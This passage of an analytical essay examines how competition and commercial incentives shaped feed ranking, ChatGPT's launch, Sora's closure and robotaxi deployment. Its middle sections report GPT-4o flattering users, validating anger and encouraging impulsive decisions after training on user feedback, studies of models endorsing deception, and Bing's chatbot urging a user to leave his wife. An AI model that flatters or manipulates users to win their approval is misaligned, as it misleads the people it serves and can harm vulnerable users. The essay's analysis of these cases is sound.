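| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
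| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see similar tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see similar tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average tweet in the engagement ranking angrier than 68% of those in the chronological one. A difference of 0.06 in users' preferences would place it above only 52%. Users therefore slightly preferred the engagement ranking's tweets overall, but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ranking's. Twitter's own experiments had found that the same kind of ranking made people spend more time on the site, so engagement was a better guide to how long people would stay than to what they said they wanted.

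Milli and colleagues also re-sorted about 20 tweets per person by what that person said they wanted to see. This made the timelines less angry and less partisan, mostly by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore make their feeds more one-sided.

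The audit recorded a single moment and can't show lasting effects on people's opinions. Its participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram's ranking that found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

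### Why the feeds kept using engagement

YouTube and Facebook spent years revising the goals they trained their feeds on, whereas Bostrom's hurried programmer would choose a simple goal and move on. They changed a measure when it no longer served them well. Clicks didn't measure whether people watched YouTube's videos, and Facebook's users had begun to interact less. Both companies feared losing people's time, which pushed them to get better at predicting what would bring people back. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this pressure did more for the feeds' direct alignment than for their social alignment, which includes the effect on voters exposed to more hostile campaigns.

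Engagement was easy to collect, which helps to explain why companies started with it. Ease doesn't explain why they continued to rely on it, because YouTube's predicted survey answers show that a large platform can estimate satisfaction for every user. Companies may have lacked a better measure in the early years, since platforms rarely observe what users say they want, as Milli and colleagues point out. But in 2020 Facebook had a tested way to reduce false content and hesitated to extend it because it might reduce interactions. That decision is the best evidence that the company kept the signal for its effect on engagement rather than for lack of an alternative.

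The reports on Facebook are weaker evidence about competition, because they describe a fear that users would leave but don't mention a competitor the users would leave for.

The companies have a good defence of their early choices. People's behaviour is evidence of their interests, and Twitter's users did slightly prefer the ranked tweets overall. They could also choose the chronological timeline. Facebook's new measure was meant to reward conversation over passive viewing, and the company accepted less viewing time. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reported Facebook's argument that political divisions were growing long before the company existed. The defence is less convincing for Facebook after the summer of 2018, when its own surveys showed that many users thought their feeds had got worse.

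### A new signal for ChatGPT

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025, when about 500 million people used the chatbot each week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

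OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with changes to memory and training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

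Adding user feedback to a model's training signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose someone asks about a bad business idea and, using invented scores, an honest reply gets 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If feedback counts for 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. If it counts for 40%, the flattering reply does, 7.2 to 6.8. The order changes once feedback counts for more than a third. OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gives each signal. El and Zou found a similar problem when they trained models to win over simulated customers.

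### The tests and the testers

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users liked it |
| Expert testers who talked to the model | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Specific launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update, kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested these with groups of users. OpenAI released the version known internally as HH because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

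The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel specifically about sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI went ahead because the users in the trial had liked the model.

Complaints began as soon as everyone had the update. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The full rollback began on Monday and took about a day. ChatGPT returned to a version from late March, which chief executive Sam Altman also considered too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep that version's improvements in mathematics, science and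 coding.

### Users who missed the flattery

The argument over how agreeable ChatGPT should be continued after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The cases don't establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, and the April update can't account for most of them because it was live for only a few days. But they raise doubts about whether people returning to a product every day always means it is useful. A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes, though it didn't establish that the chatbot was the cause.

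In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and better at handling signs of distress. Some users found it cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month Altman announced that customers could choose a friendlier personality.

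OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that their feedback had shaped the personality of later models. That percentage probably understates the model's appeal, because most people used the free service and couldn't select it. Even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users trying to recreate the model. Developers could still use the original through OpenAI's API.

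### Flattery in later models

Research published since then suggests that models other than GPT-4o also flatter users, and that flattery is hard for a company to give up. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

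Participants also trusted the flattering model more. In the 2025 preprint of the study, those who had a live conversation with it rated it 8% higher for reliable performance and 9% higher for moral trustworthiness than others rated a non-sycophantic model. A company that trained a model on those ratings would teach it to flatter, even if the company didn't intend to.

Choice experiments give similar results. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic model was picked by 54.6%, compared with about 33% expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen model understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful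 advice.

Making a model more objective may lower its ratings. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) discussed their opinions with one of four versions of a model. They rated their satisfaction with the objective version at 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. The ordinary version scored about as well as the two that the researchers had made sycophantic, perhaps because it was already quite sycophantic.

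These studies seem to conflict with the uproar of April 2025. People may enjoy moderate flattery but notice and resent it when it becomes extreme, or the users who complain in public may differ from those who take part in trials. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 9.5% of the online discussions it examined expressed serious concern about sycophancy, for instance because it validated harmful thoughts, but that some users valued the support.

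### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI trained on user feedback partly because ratings are easy to collect in huge numbers, whereas the company would have to follow people for months to learn whether the chatbot's advice had helped them. Its promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction resembles YouTube's move to surveys but is harder to keep because the results take longer to appear.

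It is less plausible that nobody had a better measure. OpenAI's main reward signal already restrained sycophancy, and the company had published guidelines against sycophantic behavior in its model. Anthropic, a competitor, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI could have built its own test before April 2025, though it would still have had to decide how much flattery was too much.

Retention is the best-supported explanation for the choice of HH. Other versions had also done well on intelligence and safety, but users preferred HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The public record doesn't show whether the managers were thinking about rivals when they chose it. The October memo mentions competitive pressure, but it was written six months later about a different model. Together, the two episodes suggest that competition is more likely to have affected how agreeable ChatGPT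 was than to have determined what it could do.

The strongest defence of the launch is that most of the evidence supported it. Users in a trial had preferred the new version, it had done well on the standard tests, and the objection came from some testers who had a bad feeling about it that they couldn't quantify. A company that blocked every update over such a feeling would release little, and might often be wrong to block them. Thumbs-down ratings also usually identify real faults. When the flattery became obvious, OpenAI withdrew the update within days, published an unusually detailed account of its mistake, and committed to blocking future launches over testers' doubts even when trial results were good.

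That defence applies better to the April decision than to what followed. By October OpenAI had seen that its users' approval could reward flattery, and it had a safer model that some of them liked less. Offering a choice of personalities respects adults' preferences, but it also leaves the decision about flattery partly to users, and people in the experiments trusted the flattering model more.

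## Products launched or dropped for commercial reasons

When OpenAI chose between versions of GPT-4o, it was adjusting a product that hundreds of millions of people already used. Companies also decide whether and when to offer a capability at all. The best-known examples are OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which Google and Microsoft released their own chatbots, and its announcement in March 2026 that it would close the video generator Sora.

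### What OpenAI could already do

OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3, a large language model, since 2020. GPT-3 simply continued whatever text a customer typed, so getting a useful answer often took a carefully written prompt with examples. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI made it easier to use:

1. Forty contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
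2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings.
3. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 towards answers that the second model scored highly.

The contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, over GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) over the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When an answer should have contained only information from the request, as in a summary, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

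Businesses could use models like the one behind ChatGPT through OpenAI's API months before ChatGPT existed. In Patel's interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, said that its underlying model, GPT-3.5, finished training in early 2022. His team spent most of that year on a conversational version and let friends and family try it. GPT-4 finished training in August. It sometimes gave amazing answers, but it also made things up and occasionally produced what Schulman called "pretty unhinged outputs", so OpenAI didn't consider it ready. Staff were so excited by GPT-4 that they forgot about the chat project for a while.

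Schulman also thought that an instruction-following model released a little before ChatGPT would have come fairly close to it if given a chat interface, although it was less accurate about facts and its own limits. This was almost certainly davinci-003, which VentureBeat covered in the same article as ChatGPT. The closest substitute had therefore been on sale for only days, so the popular story that a finished capability was waiting for a chat interface is only about half right.

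### What Google held back

Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with 137 billion parameters that could look up facts with a search tool before replying. Crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, judged its replies more interesting than those written by other crowdworkers.

Among LaMDA's replies that made claims about the outside world, reliable sources supported 73.2%. When Thoppilan and colleagues had the model speak as Mount Everest to teach people about the mountain, about 30% of its replies contained facts that nobody could trace to a known source. They described LaMDA as a recipe that Google might eventually use to make finished products. In August 2022 Google let some people try it in a small test app.

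ChatGPT's success led Google employees to ask at a company meeting in December 2022 whether Google had missed a chance. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, which drew on a CNBC report, says that chief executive Sundar Pichai and head of AI Jeff Dean replied that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", and that they worried about answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* reports that they also said Google had similar capabilities. Earlier that month, senior vice president James Manyika had spoken publicly of the technology's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges", as Curry (2022) reports in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*.

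Protecting search revenue is another possible reason, though Pichai and Dean didn't give it. Search advertising brought in more than half the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements. An established company gains less from a new product that takes sales from its old one, which economists call the replacement effect.

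Suppose, with invented figures, that launching a chatbot would earn Google $20 million but take $30 million from its search revenue, for a net loss of $10 million. If a rival's chatbot has already taken $25 million of that search revenue, launching would take only the remaining $5 million, and Google would gain $15 million. The rival's launch has made the chatbot worth releasing, even though it is no easier to build. A start-up with no search business would gain $20 million in either case.

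No public evidence shows that Google's managers made this calculation. Reputation and revenue are also hard to separate here, because people who stop trusting Google's answers may search less.

### The rivals' response

The first four months went quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public for free |
| December 2022 | Pichai and Dean defend holding LaMDA back |
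| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft presents a chatbot for its search engine, Bing |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 21 March 2023 | Google begins opening Bard to the public |

The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Some estimates put ChatGPT's users at 100 million by January (MIT Technology Review, *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from*, 2023). An advertisement for Bard, Google's rival chatbot, then included a wrong claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. In March, Google's staff were still questioning Pichai, the chief executive, about the chatbot, and the head of Bard told them that it was a collaborative service and "not search" (Mollman, *Google’s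 head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, 2023).

Bing had a small share of the search market, so Microsoft had much less to lose and the replacement effect barely applied to it. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market it gained would be worth $2 billion a year. It released its chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4, five weeks before OpenAI released that model under its own name.

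The faults that had worried OpenAI soon appeared. Bing's chatbot insisted to one user that the year was 2022. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft set a limit of five questions per conversation. The company hadn't expected people to talk to a search engine for hours, and it argued that only public use would reveal such problems.

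Within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google went from defending its caution to announcing a product based on the model it had held back. This change nearly isolates the effect of competition, because the launch increased the pressure on Google while a reliable chatbot remained about as hard to build.

Google learned from ChatGPT's launch that millions of people would use a chatbot that made mistakes, and that the mistakes didn't ruin its developer. In the timing model, a firm that waits learns from its rival's launch in this way and may then sensibly follow. But Google also seems to have been in a hurry. It announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event and missed an error that a quick search would have caught. If it had only been acting on what it learned from ChatGPT, it would have had no particular reason to rush.

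Google later became more tolerant of mistakes. After it added AI-written answers to its search results, its head of search, Liz Reid, told staff that it wouldn't hold back such features over "occasional problems", according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*. Its models had also improved by then, so the shift can't be attributed to competition alone.

### A new method and a free website

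The launch of ChatGPT reflected both technical progress and OpenAI's choice of date. OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, but added conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's lines. In an example OpenAI chose for its launch post, a user asks about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer accepts the false premise, while ChatGPT's answer notes that Columbus died in 1506.

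Schulman told Patel that the chat format made training easier. The people who wrote and rated answers struggled with the vague instruction "Complete this text helpfully", but they had a good sense of how a helpful assistant should behave, so the model's behaviour became more consistent. Chat was therefore partly a solution to a technical problem, which supports the difficulty explanation.

ChatGPT's price, public website and release date were business choices. OpenAI made it free and called it a research preview, released to collect feedback. The company admitted that the model sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, as Google feared LaMDA would. Nobody tested the two models in the same way, so their error rates aren't comparable. OpenAI's John Schulman thought LaMDA was built more for entertaining role play than for work such as fixing code. Both companies knew that their chatbots made confident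 mistakes, but only Google considered this a reason to delay release.

OpenAI may have hurried to get ahead of products its rivals had not yet released. In February 2023 Roose reported, from unnamed sources, that some OpenAI executives had worried that other companies would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. In mid-November 2022 they told staff to update an unreleased chatbot, which came out about two weeks later. If the report is right, competition affected OpenAI as well as its rivals, and OpenAI released its weaker model first because the stronger one needed more work.

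Nobody seems to have known how many people wanted a chatbot. Only 8.4% of the customer requests that Ouyang and colleagues sampled were for chat, compared with 45.6% for generating text. Schulman thought outsiders could have built something close to ChatGPT by putting OpenAI's models through several more rounds of training, but none produced a comparable hit. The ranking rule uses forecast revenue, and the forecasts for chat were probably far too low before November 2022. That would have delayed chatbots even if they were easy to build and rivals were close behind.

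### From Sora's preview to its closure

OpenAI had a better idea of what a popular chatbot was worth by the time it turned to video. In February 2024 it previewed Sora, which makes short videos from written descriptions. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI did not release an updated version, Sora Turbo, until ten months later, when Runway, Luma, Kling and Minimax already had products of their own. OpenAI said Sora Turbo was much faster than the previewed version, which suggests that running costs were part of the reason for the delay.

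In September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora 2 with a social media app that let people put themselves and their friends into videos. OpenAI compared the model to GPT-3.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. At first the app grew quickly, reaching a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Disney agreed in December to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

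Downloads of OpenAI's Sora app fell by 32% between November and December 2025, when most apps do well, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*. In January they fell by 45%. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app shut on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for businesses' API access.

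In its statement, OpenAI mentioned the growing demand for computing and said that the Sora team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. Axios reported that every leading AI company was short of computing, and that OpenAI was putting its money and chips into business products as competition from Anthropic and Google increased. A week earlier, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, had told employees to pause "side quests" and focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*.

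Closing Sora also eliminated a category of copyright and safety risk before a possible initial public offering, as Axios pointed out. OpenAI had restricted videos of public figures, including Martin Luther King Jr., only after protests by families and an actors' union, according to OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

### When chips have a better use

A shortage of computing power can lead a company to drop a product that works and is profitable. Suppose a company has 100 racks of chips. Its video service uses 40 of them and earns $1.5 million per rack each year. Its coding service earns $2.5 million per rack and has enough customers to use all 100. With more chips, the company would run both services at full size. With only 100 racks, it gains $40 million a year by closing the video service and using those racks for coding.

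The example also shows how competition in one market can lead a company to drop a product in another. If Anthropic is winning over programmers who may never return to OpenAI, each server rack that OpenAI moves to coding is worth more than the revenue it brings in this year. Work on coding also speeds up a laboratory's own research.

Reports on OpenAI's closure of Sora fit a commercial explanation. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI moved Sora's computing to Spud, a new model for coding and business products, before it announced the closure. The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, adds that OpenAI cancelled training runs for new video models and that pressure from Anthropic was the deciding factor.

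### What Sora cost

The amount of computing the closure freed is uncertain. The Journal's figure of about $1 million a day comes from one unnamed person, whom Kotaku quotes as saying that Sora was "losing" that amount. Because a loss is net of revenue, the running cost would have been higher. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026), an opinion piece, repeats an estimate of $15 million a day. The gap might partly reflect timing, since use was much heavier just after the launch.

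| | $1 million a day | $15 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over a year | about $365 million | about $5.5 billion |
| Compared with projected research computing for 2026 (about $19 billion) | 2% | 29% |
| Cost per daily user, with 500,000 users | $2 | $30 |

Barber and Denain's projection for OpenAI covers research and development, not the cost of serving customers, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. If the lower estimate is right, closing the app freed few chips, and the shortage is a weak explanation unless the cancelled training runs were large. The higher estimate would make the shortage a strong explanation.

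Even the lower figure, a loss of $2 a day for each daily user, comes to about $60 a month, three times the price of the ChatGPT Plus subscription that included limited use of Sora. The app also gave non-paying users about five ten-second videos a day.

### Difficulty, weak demand and rivalry

High running costs are themselves a technical difficulty. Video needs far more computing than text, as Tech Brew's *OpenAI gives up on Hollywood dreams* notes, and finding a cheaper way to generate it would be a research achievement. If a clip had cost as little to generate as a paragraph of text, OpenAI could have kept Sora running for its remaining users at little expense. On this reading, the chip shortage only revealed that the technology wasn't ready for a free consumer app.

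The difficulty also differed between companies. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) cites industry sources who thought Sora lagged behind competing models. *Why Sora failed* (2026), by the investment research firm Sacra, attributes the lead of Sora's rivals partly to their video platforms. Google owns YouTube, ByteDance created TikTok and Kuaishou runs Kwai. Sacra says each platform supplies about 1,000 terabytes of new video a day, along with records of what people watched. OpenAI had to get video through deals with companies such as Shutterstock and Disney.

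Weak demand could also explain why OpenAI closed the Sora app, even without competition. According to the Journal, the app peaked at about a million users and fell to under 500,000, so a monopolist with plenty of chips might have closed it too. Disney's investment wasn't enough to change the decision, since it would have been less than 1% of the roughly $120 billion OpenAI had just raised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) describes the deal as consisting entirely of stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares, with no cash licensing fee.

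Weak demand probably explains why OpenAI chose Sora when it needed to cut something, while rivalry over coding explains why it made the cut in March. The closure was abrupt, which supports this account of the timing. OpenAI was still updating Sora in the week it announced the closure, and the Disney deal was barely three months old, so the company doesn't seem to have been winding the product down as its audience shrank. However, OpenAI could also have hurried because it was preparing to sell shares, and the reporting isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

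### The companies that kept video

Tech Brew reported that Google and many well-funded start-ups were still selling video generators, a business that had reportedly attracted $3 billion of venture capital in the previous year.

The pattern fits the explanation based on alternative uses of chips:

| Company | Own video platform | Large rival use for its chips | Video generator after March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
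| OpenAI | No, apart from Sora | Yes | Closed |
| Google | YouTube | Yes | Kept |
| ByteDance | TikTok | Yes | Kept |
| Start-ups such as Runway | No | No | Kept |

OpenAI was the only company that had both a pressing use for its chips elsewhere and no established video business to support. Google also aimed its generator, Veo, at professional editors, according to PetaPixel, and professionals are more likely than people making joke videos to pay what a clip costs. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and PetaPixel doubts that Veo makes money either. Google may be able to bear a loss for longer than OpenAI can.

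Because these products survived, Sora's closure is limited evidence about the order in which capabilities are deployed. Customers could buy video generation from other companies before Sora's release and after its closure, so OpenAI's decision changed only who sold it. When several companies can supply a capability, one company's commercial reasons can remove or delay it only if the others share those reasons.

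### What famous cases can prove

Google held LaMDA back for well over a year, then released a product based on it within months of a rival's launch. So companies don't always deploy a capability as soon as they have it, and technical progress isn't the only thing that can end the wait.

Neither case shows how often companies launch or drop products for commercial reasons. Journalists write about surprising gaps between a demonstration and a product, so a product that goes on sale as soon as it works gets no such coverage. Outsiders rarely hear about projects that managers cancel before showing them to anyone. The explanations also come largely from people with an interest in them. Schulman was recalling his own project, and a company that hopes to sell shares has good reason to describe dropping a product as a matter of focus.

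The gaps themselves are informative, though rough:

| Capability | Start of the wait | Wide release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, as Bard | Announced, May 2021 | March 2023 | 22 months |
| GPT-3.5, as ChatGPT | Trained, early 2022 | November 2022 | about 10 months |
| GPT-4 | Trained, August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Sora | Previewed, February 2024 | December 2024 | 10 months |

Companies spent part of each gap on technical work, so business decisions account for only the rest. If these gaps are typical, managers could reverse the release order of two capabilities that became feasible within a year or two of each other, but not of two that became feasible ten years apart. These famous cases may understate the longest gaps, because the table omits capabilities that companies never released.

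A fairer sample would start from demonstrations instead of products. Researchers could list everything the largest developers demonstrated in a given year, then record how reliable each capability was at the time, whether a rival already sold something similar, and how many months passed before release. If developers waited less time to release a capability when a rival had already launched a similar one, among capabilities of similar reliability and market size, that would be much better evidence for the effect of competition than ChatGPT or Sora.

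## Products in demand that came late or were restricted

Chatbots and video generators show what companies do with capabilities they already have. Driverless taxis and the most powerful AI models of 2026 are a harder test of whether competition decides what is deployed first. Customers wanted them and rivals were racing to offer them, yet companies released them years late or only to selected users. Products like these should attract heavy spending and come out early if competition decides, but take a long time to arrive if technical difficulty does.

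### Money and missed forecasts

Google began its driverless car project in 2009 and later turned it into a separate company, Waymo. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience such cars within five years. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, about three years later than Brin had predicted and only in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

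Other forecasts were less accurate. General Motors bought the start-up Cruise in 2016 and planned to launch a robotaxi service in 2019, but didn't. It spent over $10 billion on Cruise before giving up on robotaxis in 2024. In 2019, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

People used driverless cars once they were available. Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone, using data from the state's regulator. Money and demand were both present, so the competition explanation correctly predicts the spending but not the date of deployment.

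### The last rare events

A self-driving car has to be far more reliable than a chatbot. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. At an average of 25 mph, that is more than 10,000 hours of driving, or about five years of full-time work.

Ordinary traffic is the easier part. The difficulty comes from situations that are individually rare but common when taken together, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, and that a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. The number of miles a company has driven then determines how often its cars meet something new:

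| Miles driven so far | Kinds not yet met | Average distance to the next new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 905 | 11,000 miles |
| 10 million | about 368 | 27,000 miles |
| 50 million | about 7 | 1.5 million miles |

The numbers are invented, and real cars can often handle new situations. But the numbers show why a car that seems nearly finished after a million miles can need many more years of work, and why forecasters who watched good demonstrations were too optimistic.

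*Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper Sega, reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get round highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entry into active construction zones an immediate danger to the public. Waymo stopped selling freeway rides in all its markets but continued testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

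### How many miles show that a car is safe

Proving that a car is safe takes longer than making it seem safe. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous as that, the chance of its driving *N* million miles without a death would be

e^(−*N*/80).

This probability falls below 5%, the usual standard of statistical evidence, at about 240 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 11 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the required distance to about 380 million miles.

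Less serious crashes are much more frequent, so they provide evidence sooner. It would typically take no more than about three million miles of driving to show that a car had halved the rate of crashes with injuries, but nearly 900 million to show that it had halved the death rate. In terms of Wei's conditions, safety is fairly quick to check on minor crashes but extremely slow to check on deaths.

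Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They were adding about 50 million every quarter. Waymo compares its crashes with estimates for human drivers on the same streets in five cities:

| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% fewer |
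| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% fewer |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% fewer |
| Injury in a crash between vehicles at an intersection | 96% fewer |

Waymo produced these figures itself, and they look better partly because its cars often drive empty. Hubbard found that nearly half the miles the cars now drive in California carry no passenger. An empty taxi has no occupant to injure, while a car with a human driver always has at least one. Empty cars can't explain the results for pedestrians and cyclists, so most of the safety advantage is probably real.

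Waymo couldn't have waited for this statistical evidence before launching. When it opened in Phoenix, it had only a tiny fraction of 240 million driverless miles and relied on simulation and tests with safety drivers. So the need for statistical proof doesn't explain why it waited until 2020. It waited mostly because its cars didn't work well enough before then.

Low profits might explain the slow spread since then. A taxi that drives empty for half its miles has to cover its costs from the other half, so a service can be technically ready in a city and still lose money there. However, Waymo has kept adding cities, which suggests its investors expect the costs to fall.

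### Waymo's sensors and Tesla's cameras

Waymo and Tesla, the two best-known American robotaxi companies, chose different approaches. Waymo's cars combine cameras and radar with lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and the company maps each city in detail before it offers rides there. Tesla relies on cameras, which are cheap and already fitted to the cars it sells.

Tesla's design is one that a company under commercial pressure might choose. If the software worked, an update could turn millions of customers' cars into taxis, and Tesla would not need an expensive fleet. Tesla has also sold its software for years as "Full Self-Driving" to drivers who must stay ready to take over.

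Driving with human supervision and driving without it are different capabilities because they require different levels of reliability. Tesla could sell the first while still working on the second. Commercial pressure shaped what Tesla sold and what it called the product, but it didn't make unsupervised driving arrive on time.

The sensor-heavy design carried paying passengers without a driver first, by more than five years. Tesla began charging for rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. As late as August 2026, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, described progress as slow and reported that the Austin fleet now appeared to be fully autonomous. The two companies compare as follows in late 2026:

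| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Miles without a driver or safety monitor | 271.3 million by the end of June | Nearly 2 million by the end of September |
| Service area | 15 markets | Parts of six metropolitan areas |
| Vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas, November | 1,321 | 1,507 |

The figures for Tesla's miles and service area come from UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), which relays a report by the electric-car site Electrek. According to the article, Tesla's robotaxis mostly use low-speed routes and avoid highways, and California requires a safety driver in each one.

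Tesla leads only on registrations, and a registered car isn't necessarily carrying riders, as Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes. In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, couldn't establish whether that total included supervised miles. It probably did, since otherwise Tesla would have driven more than 8 million unsupervised miles in about two months.

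The companies also differ in staff, software and how long they have worked on taxis, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sensors. Tesla has told owners of one older generation of its cars that the cars will never drive unsupervised, but the reason is the onboard computer, not the cameras. Tesla may catch up quickly if its software becomes reliable, because its cars are cheap. It has begun inviting customers to buy the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, for $29,990 plus a monthly subscription. Tesla currently expects to let customers' cars drive unsupervised no earlier than the second quarter of 2027, and only inside its robotaxi zones.

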